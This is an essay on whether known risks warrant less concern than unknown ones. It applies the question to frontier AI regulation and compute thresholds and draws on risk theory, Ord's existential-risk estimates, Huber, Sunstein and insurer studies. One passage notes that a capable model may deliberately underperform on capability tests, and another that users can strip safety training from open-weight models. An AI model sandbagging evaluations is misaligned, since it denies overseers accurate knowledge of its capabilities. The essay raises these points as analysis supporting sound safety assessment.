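# Are known risks less worrying than unknown risks?

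## What the claim says and what its terms mean

In risk assessment, a hazard is a thing or condition that can cause harm, and a risk is the harm it may cause, judged by its probability and severity. A known risk is one that somebody has identified and documented. An unknown risk is one that the people exposed to it, or responsible for it, have not identified. People who assess new technologies often assume that a known risk deserves less concern than an unknown one, reasoning that somebody has already studied it and probably done something about it.

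In AI policy, the assumption that known risks are less worrying than unknown ones supports the claim that lagging developers warrant less concern than leading ones. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached at a given time. A leading developer's models are the first to reach a given level, and a lagging developer's models reach it later. The claim also requires that companies behind the frontier run only risks that the leaders have already brought to light, which someone could doubt even if they accept that known risks are less worrying.

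Parts of this argument appear in several proposals for regulating advanced models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, reason that the developers who spend most on computation will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first, so overseeing them addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". Novelty matters because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, considers a statute that could regulate "unknown" models, whose risks may be unfamiliar and unpredictable, but exempt "known" models, which regulators understand well and which pose only known risks. A model would leave the regulated category once regulators knew it well enough. The paper says this rule might be hard to apply, since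 lawmakers would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a regulator with the power to sort the models.

Existing laws mostly use a cruder test, the compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. A fixed threshold doesn't account for who is ahead. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture a median of only 14 to 16 models a year. This moving threshold stops covering a model once the largest training run exceeds ten times its compute, even if nobody has made the model safer. That makes much more sense if danger comes from being ahead than if it comes from what the model can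 do.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado reports that EU law already lets a developer above its threshold rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Maldonado wants American law to follow the current frontier too.

These proposals apply a distinction between risks to models, and then to companies, which can lose relevant information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier AI as both amplifying existing risks and introducing qualitatively new challenges. A single model can therefore carry both known and unknown risks, and it should be called a "known model" only if someone has checked that it carries no unknown ones.

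### Identified, explained, quantified, controlled

A risk can be "known" in at least four ways. People have identified a risk when they can name the hazard and the harm. They have explained it when they can say how the hazard produces the harm. They have quantified it when they have estimated its probability and severity. They have controlled it when they have put in place a measure, called a control, that lowers the probability or severity of the harm.

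*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, includes a steam valve among its examples for a risk matrix, the grid on which engineers plot probability against severity. The estimated chance that the valve emits steam when opened and scalds a worker is 1 in 10. Suppose a worker sees the steam and names the risk, a fitter explains it by tracing the leak to a worn seal, and the estimate quantifies it. The next person to open the valve is still just as likely to get burnt until someone fits a new seal or a guard.

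People don't always learn how often a harm happens, what causes it and how to avoid it in the same order. Staff at a plant may count scaldings for years before anyone finds the cause, and workers may learn to stand clear of a valve that nobody has examined.

The other entries in the example are a collapsing tower that kills bystanders (1 in 100), a heat exchanger that explodes and maims someone (1 in 1,000) and a toxic gas leak that poisons an operator (1 in 10,000). Engineers have identified and quantified all the hazards in the example, yet the probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, so we can infer almost nothing about a risk's size from the fact that it is known.

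The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act, sets out a process similar to these stages. Developers who sign it identify a model's large-scale risks, analyse each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developers add safeguards and assess the model again. A developer can therefore document a risk fully and add no new safeguard because it judged the risk acceptable. That may be the right decision, but it means that a thorough record of a risk doesn't prove that anyone has reduced it.

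### Known to whom

At each stage, it also matters who has the knowledge. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 critique of AI companies' safety policies by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, borrows a distinction from the petroleum industry. A "Known" risk is one that the organisation has formally documented, along with either management's explicit sign-off or a plan to mitigate it. An "Unknown" risk is one that the institution did not expect to exist, "even if it was known to someone". For example, a pump operator may have understood for years that a certain gauge sticks, and why, while the risk remains Unknown to the company. Collman and colleagues regard turning Unknown risks into Known ones as a primary function of risk management, and investigators of accidents and near misses follow procedures meant to do this.

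The petroleum usage is stricter than ordinary speech about who must know of a risk, but it requires less action in response. A risk becomes Known when a manager signs the form, even if the manager repairs nothing.

So it helps to ask separately whether a lone expert, the system's operator, the industry and the public know of a risk. An expert may see a danger but lack the authority to install a control, which the operator can do. If operators share their accident reports, other companies may learn from them and avoid repeating the accidents, which researchers call vicarious learning. Members of the public can sometimes avoid a hazard or press for a remedy, but not while knowledge of it stays inside a firm.

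The argument for going easy on lagging developers depends heavily on their learning from the experience of leading ones. If a leading developer records a danger only in its internal files, that danger is a known risk for the leader but remains an unknown risk, no matter how much time passes, for a rival that has neither seen the files nor found the danger itself.

Knowledge can also stop at the first stage. In the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set conditions for strengthening its safeguards, Anthropic recognised potential risks from highly persuasive models. It left them out of its commitments because it judged that the capability was not yet sufficiently understood. Collman and colleagues call this a known risk and object to the omission. In their view, a well-supported estimate that the chance of catastrophe is below some figure would justify leaving it out,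 but a lack of understanding does not. The case also doesn't fit the usual assumption about novelty, since the poorly understood risk received less attention than the well-understood ones.

### Unidentified harms and uncertain odds

A risk is ambiguous when people have identified the possible harm but can't say how likely it is. Highly persuasive AI is an example. Ambiguous risks are easy to confuse with unknown risks because people call both "uncertain".

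In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people can measure the odds and used "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. An outcome that everybody has identified can therefore be either a risk or an uncertainty.

Many people prefer a bet with stated odds to one with unstated odds. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, concerns outcomes they can already name. People can't prefer or avoid a particular harm that hasn't occurred to them, but they can estimate the probability of the whole class of such harms. Collman and colleagues give the example of a company estimating a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways it has not anticipated. They argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster has very different practical implications from a 2% or a 0.2% chance.

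A figure like that rests on thin evidence, and two careful people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. But the claim that known risks are less worrying compares them with unknown risks, so anyone who won't estimate the unknown risks even roughly has no basis for saying they are larger.

### What "less worrying" can mean

Someone who calls a risk less worrying may mean that it will do less harm on average or that its worst outcome is milder, and the two can differ. Collman and colleagues observe, for example, that car crashes kill and maim very large numbers of people, but nobody expects them to end civilisation. Similarly, a hazard that is certain to kill one person and a hazard with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people have the same expected harm, one death, but very different worst cases, which the average doesn't show. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*,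 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) survey the limits that other industries place on acceptable risk and find that these seem to be set as several pairs of likelihood and severity far more often than as one pair.

"Less worrying" may also mean that less remains to be found out. This sense is probably the easiest to defend, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, mainly relies on it. They think it is most important for regulators to cover models above the current frontier, because these may have "unprecedented and hard-to-predict dangerous capabilities". Since regulators act partly out of precaution, Heim and Koessler expect the threshold to move up as understanding improves. They add that a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society fails to adapt to rising capabilities.

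Heim and Koessler generally want a compute threshold to trigger oversight and closer examination, not to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. Their reasoning thus supports asking fewer questions about a familiar model, but not removing its safeguards.

A familiar risk can also be less worrying in the sense that it creates less need for new rules. People often argue this from marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what existing products already make possible. If ninety-nine models can already write a convincing fraudulent email, a hundredth may add little, although the total harm from all hundred could be large. We can't tell from the harm's familiarity whether existing rules cover it adequately or whether any such rules exist. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that one advantage of handling unknown dangers separately is that regulators can evaluate and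 mitigate the better-understood ones more precisely. This is an advantage only if someone continues to mitigate the better-understood dangers.

### Expected harm after controls

For the first of these meanings, lower average harm, a simple formula makes the comparison definite:

expected harm = exposure × probability of harm per exposure × severity

Exposure is how often and how widely actors encounter a hazard, and how many of them do. Probability and severity are assessed with current controls in place, so the result measures residual risk, the risk that remains despite those controls. The calculation excludes controls that are documented but not used.

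Exposure is the easiest term to overlook. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. At that rate, the expected number of such failures is 0.01 a year for a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, and 0.1 for one that flies 100 million. The expected harm is ten times greater in the larger fleet, even though its aircraft are just as safe.

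In an invented example, two hazards have equal exposure and equal severity. The known hazard harms 2 in every 1,000 users without a control, and 0.2 in 1,000 when a control that removes 90% of the harm is in use everywhere. The unidentified hazard harms 0.5 in 1,000, and no control targets it because nobody knows it exists. On these figures the known hazard is the smaller worry, which matches the claim.

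Suppose, though, that only half the operators use the control, and that all operators have the same number of users. Half the users then face a rate of 2 per 1,000 and the other half a rate of 0.2 per 1,000, so the average is 1.1 per 1,000. The known hazard is now more than twice as harmful as the unidentified one. In general, if a share *u* of operators use the control, the average rate is 2 × (1 − 0.9*u*) per 1,000.

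| Share of operators using the control | Known hazard (harmed per 1,000 users) | Unidentified hazard (harmed per 1,000 users) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Five in six | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The two hazards are equal when five in six operators use the control, so the claim fails here even if 80% of operators use it. It would also fail at full adoption if the control removed less than 75% of the harm, or if the known hazard reached more than two and a half times as many people. Different starting numbers would change these thresholds. People living with the unidentified hazard also could not know the example's figure of 0.5 in 1,000; they would have only the kind of rough guess described above.

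Controls can drop out of use without any operator choosing to abandon them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. Collman and colleagues point out that users can easily remove the safety training from such a model. After the release, the developer still knows about the hazard, but the share of copies that keep their safety training may shrink.

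The average of 1.1 also doesn't show who bears the harm. Customers of the operators without the control face ten times the rate that other customers face, and four times the rate from the unidentified hazard. If lagging developers disproportionately lack the control, the claim is wrong about the companies it is supposed to excuse. The EU code partly guards against this. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a developer that has demonstrated the safety of its largest model has little extra to do for the smaller models released alongside it, provided it applies similar mitigations to them.

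## Three views of known and unknown risks

People who calculate expected harm the same way can still disagree about whether known risks are usually smaller. Their positions fall roughly into three groups. On the understanding view, a risk that people understand usually warrants less worry because understanding it lets them protect themselves. On the comparative view, only a risk's probability, its severity and the cost of reducing it matter, and familiarity is at best a clue to those. On the persistence view, a known risk can deserve more worry than a new one because it has lasted even though people know about it. Most writers on the subject fit one of these views imperfectly, and some give evidence against their own.

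### The understanding view

The case for the understanding view has three premises:

1. People can design a control only for a hazard that they have identified.
2. Understanding how a hazard works puts an upper limit on how severe people should expect its harm to be.
3. The longer people have known about a hazard, the more time society has had to adapt to it.

If these are true, and we know nothing else about two hazards, we should expect the better-understood one to do less harm. This is a claim about averages, so a single neglected hazard doesn't refute it.

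*Frontier AI Regulation* applies the premise about controls to AI. It defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, whether or not anyone has found such capabilities in them. Many of the practices it recommends have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so a definition limited to models with known dangers would start them too late. It also suggests a possible future standard that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations of models, presumably so that each new model resembles one that people have already studied.

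The paper gives two other reasons for regulation. Developers find it hard to stop people misusing a model after its release, and models can spread quickly to people who evade the safeguards. Both problems remain when everybody knows about the danger. The paper also predicts that, as people identify dangerous systems, regulators will be able to pick out training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, even if those runs don't advance the state of the art. So its argument for watching novel models closely doesn't imply that regulators should ignore later models with the same capabilities.

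Climate science is a good example of how understanding a risk can limit how severe we expect it to be. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes research on climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. For about forty years, scientists put the likely range at 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher figure. The United Nations' climate panel has now narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C and thinks it 95% likely that the true figure is below 5°C, so extreme warming looks less probable than it did.

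Ord points out that this research did not change the climate itself. The research on sensitivity showed that the risk had been smaller all along, whereas cuts in emissions reduced it. Understanding reduces worry only when it rules out the worst outcomes. The research could have shown a larger risk instead, and it also made the mildest outcomes look less likely.

Collman and colleagues think that frontier AI developers can't yet set such a limit on how bad a failure could be. Bridge engineers, by contrast, know that a badly built bridge may collapse and kill people, but that it won't kill a billion people.

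Collman and colleagues compare the situation to walking into a minefield, where people should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and take precautions against those they still can't detect. The researchers examined safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published between December 2023 and March 2025. Most of the companies did best at managing dangers they had already identified. Some tried to improve detection, but the frameworks largely made no allowance for dangers the companies had missed. Google DeepMind, for example, based its capability thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm.

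Their remedy is to estimate the total risk, which includes the chances that a company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, fails to detect it, or can't mitigate it. Suppose a dangerous capability appears and each of these failures has a 10% chance if the company has avoided the earlier ones. The chance that the danger gets through is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the company perfected its mitigations, the chance would fall only to 19%, because mitigations don't help with a danger that nobody has anticipated or detected. The numbers are invented, but they show how a company can handle known dangers very well and still remove less than half of the total risk.

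Detection is also difficult. Collman and colleagues note that a test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because later users may draw out capabilities that the test missed, and a capable model may deliberately underperform. A company can therefore know about a type of danger without knowing that its own model poses it.

Mature industries assume they have probably missed some hazards. Collman and colleagues attribute the rarity of nuclear meltdowns to deep understanding of the plants and to redundant safety systems, which often let operators recover even from several unprecedented failures. This supports their criticism of AI companies, but it counts against the premise that people can control only what they have identified. Ord's talk gives another counterexample, which is that better air filtration and germ-killing ultraviolet light can slow the spread of a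 virus nobody has discovered yet. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that people can tailor controls only to hazards they have identified, while general precautions cover some of the rest.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known numerical comparison of foreseen and unforeseen risks. The comparison covers existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, over the next 100 years.

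| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| All natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other man-made risks, such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopias | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
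| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with human values | 1 in 10 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

Ord thus thinks that an unforeseen man-made catastrophe is about 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war, and more than 300 times as likely as one from all natural hazards together. His estimate for natural hazards is low because humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. He has much less evidence about unforeseen risks, but he observes that scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of the ones in his book.

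These figures are one person's judgments, and Ord says each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his figure for unforeseen risks were three times too high and his figure for nuclear war three times too low, the unforeseen risks would still be nearly four times as likely (1 in 90 compared with 3 in 1,000).

But Ord's largest single figure is for a risk he can name, conflict with AI. He thinks it is three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as all unforeseen man-made sources combined, and he considers engineered pandemics as likely as those unforeseen sources to cause one. The table supports the understanding view only if an "understood" risk is one that people have explained and brought under control, since AI and engineered pandemics have been identified and their figures still aren't low. Ord told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*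 (2020) that most of our efforts should go to current and future man-made risks. That category includes both nuclear war, which people have known about since the 1940s, and dangers that nobody has thought of.

In the 2024 talk, Ord gave no new numbers and said none of his estimates had moved very far. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear overall direction.

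### The comparative view

People who hold the comparative view think familiarity is the wrong thing to look at. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The harm to expect from a risk depends on its probability and severity, and the case for reducing it depends also on what the reduction costs.
2. A risk's familiarity is at best a rough sign of these quantities, and often a misleading one.
3. New products usually replace older ones, so a rule that keeps out a new product leaves people with the risks of the old one.

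Peter Huber, an American engineer and lawyer, sets out this argument for general readers in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), a shorter version of a law review article he had just published, "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation". He observes that American law mostly sets standards for old hazards and screens new ones. Under standard-setting, a company carries on as usual until an agency shows that something is dangerous and tells the company what to change. Under screening, the company must first show that its product is acceptably safe. So when the evidence is inconclusive, the agency leaves the old hazard alone and refuses the new product.

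Huber illustrates the difference with benzene, which causes cancer. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal workplace safety agency had to show a significant risk before it could tighten limits on workers' exposure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which screens food additives, can refuse a new one if the manufacturer hasn't proved it safe.

The cost of regulation also affects new and old hazards differently. If testing a new pesticide costs $20 million and the manufacturer expects to make $19 million from it, the manufacturer won't submit it, even if it is completely safe. When regulators set standards for old hazards, by contrast, they usually consider what the industry can afford. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust. The agency that set the limit estimated that 15% of textile workers would still suffer from byssinosis, a lung disease, but a stricter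 limit would have cost the industry too much.

Huber worries mainly that strictness toward new hazards can preserve worse old ones. The FDA banned one type of plastic drinks bottle because small amounts of a carcinogen leached into the drink. The alternative was glass bottles, which sometimes exploded under pressure and had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic ones arrived. The law didn't let the FDA compare the two kinds of bottle, or compare the sweeteners saccharin and cyclamate. The United States banned cyclamate and kept saccharin, while Canada did the reverse, so one of the two countries had probably banned the safer product. Huber proposes that a single agency regulate all products that can substitute for one another and judge them by similar criteria.

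The comparison can include a new product's unknown risks. In a hypothetical example, an existing product harms 3 in every 1,000 users. A new one appears to harm 1 in 1,000, but there is a 10% chance that it has an undiscovered defect that would raise the rate to 10 in 1,000. The new product's expected rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 per 1,000, so banning it would do more harm than good. A ban would be worthwhile only if the chance of the defect exceeded about 22%.

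Huber also makes the much bolder claim that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than those they replace. His examples don't establish this, since he chose them to make a point and declines to say whether nuclear power or coal is safer. A new product may also let people do something no older product could, in which case its risks add to the existing ones. That seems quite likely for a model more capable than any before it.

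In *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, Huber adds that risks with better scientific information are likely to be less serious, partly because regulators examine new technologies more closely than old ones, and the new ones are safer on average. If he is right, good information goes with low risk but needn't have caused it, since regulators have been studying the safer products. Familiar hazards can remain poorly understood, and Huber mentions asbestos and wood fires. He thinks politics explains the lenient treatment of old hazards better than knowledge does. Companies and customers fight to keep the products they already have, while people who would have benefited from an excluded product usually don't know what they missed.

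The cost of reducing a risk matters partly because money affects safety. Econlib, an online economics library, quotes Huber's claim that a 15% rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. This assumes that higher income causes better health, but some of the correlation surely exists because healthier people earn more. Even if income had a much smaller effect on risk, regulators would have a reason to count what their rules cost.

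The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticises the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which governments should regulate whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is weak. He objects that the principle rules out every option, including regulation. A government that approves medicines slowly protects patients from bad drugs, but it also lets some patients die waiting for good ones. If it restricts nuclear power, utilities may burn more coal.

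Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they dwell on a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is. They also treat the status quo as a baseline, so they give more weight to a harm that a new product would cause than to a benefit they would miss without it. These habits make a familiar hazard seem safer than it is.

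Sunstein makes an exception for harms that could be catastrophic and to which nobody can assign a probability. For these he accepts a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle", which gives special weight to the worst case. This brings him close to the understanding view on the risks that AI safety researchers fear most, although he would still count the dangers that a precaution creates.

People who hold the understanding view can reply that comparing probabilities is fine in principle, but nobody has data on a hazard they haven't identified, and assessors tend to leave such hazards out, which amounts to setting their probability at zero. Huber calls the idea that risks are unmeasurable "intellectual rubbish", because nobody can rationally control what they can't measure. Collman and colleagues also want numbers, even rough ones, but they suspect that an honest estimate would show an unacceptable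 risk from AI development, whereas Huber expects many fears about new products to shrink when regulators look at what those products replace.

### The persistence view

The persistence view also has three premises:

1. A known risk that remains after years of attention is probably one that people find hard to control.
2. As knowledge and technology spread, more people become able to bring a known harm about.
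3. People turn their attention to newer dangers before they have dealt with older ones.

Michele Wucker popularised a version of this view in *The Gray Rhino* (2016). A gray rhino is a highly probable, high-impact threat that people neglect despite a series of warnings. She contrasts it with a "black swan", an event so improbable that hardly anybody foresees it. Wucker describes typical stages in people's response to a gray rhino: they deny the threat, muddle along, look for someone to blame or for the right remedy, panic, and finally act, sometimes too late for their knowledge of the threat to help.

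Her examples are persuasive about particular failures, but hindsight makes some threats look more obvious than they were. People also receive warnings about many disasters that never happen. To show that neglected known threats do more harm than surprises, someone would have to count both, including the false alarms.

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) give a more systematic account of why known dangers persist. They argue that research on existential risk concentrates too much on spectacular hazards that could kill everyone directly. They treat risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more likely to succumb, and they use "exposure" to mean the point of contact between the hazard and that weakness. A strong earthquake is a serious risk to a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and has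 buildings that can fall down. Because the three factors multiply, a modest hazard can cause a disaster in a society that is fragile enough.

Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some follow from being human, such as our dependence on food and air. Others exist because people fail to build a defence or act carelessly. Still others exist because somebody wants them. An intelligence service may find a flaw in the software that runs critical infrastructure and leave it unrepaired, hoping to use it against a rival. The United States accepts some danger of accidental nuclear war by keeping missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false, because it thinks this readiness strengthens deterrence. More knowledge wouldn't remove either danger, since the people responsible already know about it and have chosen to run the risk.

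Liu and colleagues' paper about overlooked paths to disaster only partly supports the persistence view, however. Many of the dangers it covers are unglamorous rather than well understood, and the researchers also criticise governments for not funding research into unknown ones. They say that slower, indirect paths to catastrophe are potentially more likely than direct ones, but they offer a classification and examples, not estimates of probability. So the paper shows how a known danger can persist, but not how often that happens.

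The premise that persistent risks are hard to control has a simple statistical basis. Suppose that people discover 100 hazards, half of them easy to fix and half hard. Each decade they fix 90% of the remaining easy ones and 10% of the remaining hard ones. After the first decade, 5 easy hazards and 45 hard ones are left. A newly discovered hazard has a 50% chance of being fixed within a decade, but one that has lasted a decade has only an 18% chance of being fixed in the next. Surviving known hazards are therefore harder to fix, on average, than new ones, even though discovery has led people to remove half of the original 100. These invented figures fit both the understanding view, which concerns all the hazards people have discovered, and the persistence view, which concerns those that remain.

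But a hazard can also persist because it is too small to be worth fixing, or because a fix would cost more than the harm. Liu and colleagues note that Americans rebuilt New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina although it remained unsafe, and that people stay in earthquake zones such as San Francisco and Tehran for reasons of culture, history and livelihood. Someone who holds the comparative view can reasonably say that these people have weighed the risk and accepted it. This reply is weaker when the people who decide aren't the ones who suffer, as when an intelligence service leaves a software flaw in place and accepts the danger for others as well as itself.

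Ord supports the premise about spreading technology. Very few people want to release a catastrophic biological weapon, but as techniques become easier, more people could do so, and it becomes more likely that one of them wants to. He thinks language models speed this up unless developers remove the relevant abilities. If each capable person independently had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one attempt would be about 0.1% with 1,000 such people and about 63% with a million. The danger can grow that much without any new discovery. Understanding may still help in the meantime, since defenders also gain time and better tools.

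Ord's talk also contains evidence on attention. When he wrote *The Precipice*, he had to remind people that nuclear war was still a threat. He now thinks the risk has grown since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, has withdrawn from the field. After Covid, biosecurity experts expected governments to overspend for a while and then lose interest, but Ord found British and American spending on defence against future pandemics disappointingly weak from the start.

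These cases show that people neglected old dangers, but not that newer ones distracted them. The Covid pandemic also provides some evidence for the understanding view, since scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the expert consensus had been that it would take at least two. But people can adapt quickly to a danger once it is hurting them and still prepare badly for the next one.

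Holders of the persistence view also object that a comparative assessor may assume people will use the controls available. Liu and colleagues warn that some recommendations depend on too optimistic a view of how rational and capable institutions are. They also worry that a simple technical fix can make things worse by giving governments an excuse to avoid harder reforms. A comparative assessor can accept all of this and raise their estimate of the probability of harm. The two sides then disagree mainly about how often institutions will fail.

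### What divides the views

Some of the disagreement is about values. Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance of killing a thousand people, and another has a chance of doing so that could be anything from 0% to 2%, with a best estimate of 1%. On the comparative view, the two are equally bad. Many people who hold the understanding view would pay more to avoid the second hazard, and they need to explain why uncertainty matters in itself. If the severity is also uncertain, they can argue instead that uncertainty can raise the expected harm, as in the economist Martin Weitzman's theorem about catastrophes whose severity has no known limit.

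The views also depend on how much risk remains unidentified. Ord's figures imply that unforeseen man-made sources account for roughly a fifth of all existential risk. If the true share is much larger, a developer that deals with every danger on its list has achieved little. If it is close to zero, the developer has little reason to set known risks aside to look for unknown ones. Nobody can count unidentified hazards directly, so any estimate must rely on the record of past discoveries or informed guesswork.

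Researchers can more easily investigate whether discovery lowers harm, provided they follow every hazard from the time people found it. A study of only the hazards that remain would make discovery look useless, because it would omit the ones that people had fixed. A study of only famous successes would make discovery look more effective than it is. Researchers would also need to measure both total harm and harm per use.

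It is also unclear whether a product's resemblance to a known one tells us anything about its safety. Under Huber's proposal, regulators would have to recognise which products can replace one another, but two products can do the same job and fail in different ways, as glass and plastic bottles do. On the understanding view, resemblance is reassuring if the new product shares the features that made the old one safe. On the persistence view, a copy may share the old product's faults as well. In AI, two models on the same side of a compute threshold may have quite different capabilities and safeguards.

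The safety of lagging developers depends heavily on whether they learn what the leaders know. But that knowledge makes a lagging developer safer only if it has the resources to use the leader's safeguard and chooses to do so, and many may face the same hazard without it.

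## Whether unknown odds make a risk worse

Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, shows up in experiments and in the prices insurers charge. It is harder to say whether this preference is justified.

### What people choose and what insurers charge

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, gives the standard demonstration. Econport, a teaching site for experimental economics, describes a version in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

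| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1 in 3 |
| II | Black | Between 0 and 2 in 3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1 in 3 and 1 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2 in 3 |

The typical person prefers bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. No estimate of the number of black balls can justify both choices. Someone who prefers I to II seems to think that black is less likely than red. But yellow wins in both III and IV, so someone who prefers IV to III seems to think that black is more likely than red. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and don't want to change their minds when they see the conflict.

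How strongly people dislike unknown odds depends on how researchers measure it. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, used an urn with 10 red balls and 20 black or white ones in unknown proportions, and looked for the chance of drawing red at which people no longer cared which bet they held. Most choices were closer to what people would do if they treated black and white as equally likely. Ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect.

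Outside the laboratory, unclear odds are only part of what makes a hazard seem unfamiliar. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on many characteristics, such as how new or how deadly they were. He and his colleagues collected more than 50,000 ratings in 1978 and 1979. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers summarised most of them with two factors. A hazard scored high on "dread" if people thought it uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who it harmed. It scored high on "unknown" if people thought it new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects.

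People's concern was much more closely related to dread than to the unknown factor. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Microwave ovens seemed unfamiliar but caused little dread, while people dreaded nuclear war even though they knew about it. A repeat of the survey in 1987 gave similar results. Experts' risk judgments weren't closely related to either factor and were nearer to the expected number of deaths. So laypeople don't generally worry about a hazard just because it is new, but they may worry a great deal about a new hazard that they also dread.

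Insurers are a useful comparison because they price uncertain losses for a living. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports surveys of three groups of insurance professionals. One of these, a survey of actuaries, had been described earlier in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992). The actuaries advised a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty covering a $100 repair on each of 100,000 units. The researchers varied the chance of failure, whether the odds were known or ambiguous, and whether the units failed independently or all together. They received 463 valid replies to 1,165 questionnaires. The table shows the median answers as a price per unit.

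| Chance of failure | Expected loss | Independent, known odds | Independent, ambiguous odds | All together, known odds | All together, ambiguous odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

When all the units had a 1% chance of failing together, ambiguity multiplied the price by nine. Kunreuther and colleagues note that these joint failures are a better test of ambiguity aversion than independent ones. If units fail independently, an insurer that merely dislikes large losses has a reason to charge more for ambiguous odds, because a mistake about the failure rate affects every unit it covers. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the multiples are imprecise, but ambiguity raised the median price in all six comparisons.

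Underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, gave similar answers. Those at 43 companies priced insurance against leaks from an underground storage tank. The chance of a $1 million loss was 1%, so the expected loss was $10,000. On average they charged the equivalent of $17,500 when both the odds and the size of the loss were known, $27,000 when the odds were ambiguous, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too.

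Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, also charged more for ambiguity. Only 9% of them answered the questionnaire, so the researchers also interviewed some. Reinsurers said they would probably cover a risk that experts disagreed about, perhaps at a higher price. But they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected "there is something you don't know that could make a difference". They were worried partly about customers who know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Their distinction is close to the one between an ambiguous risk and an unknown one.

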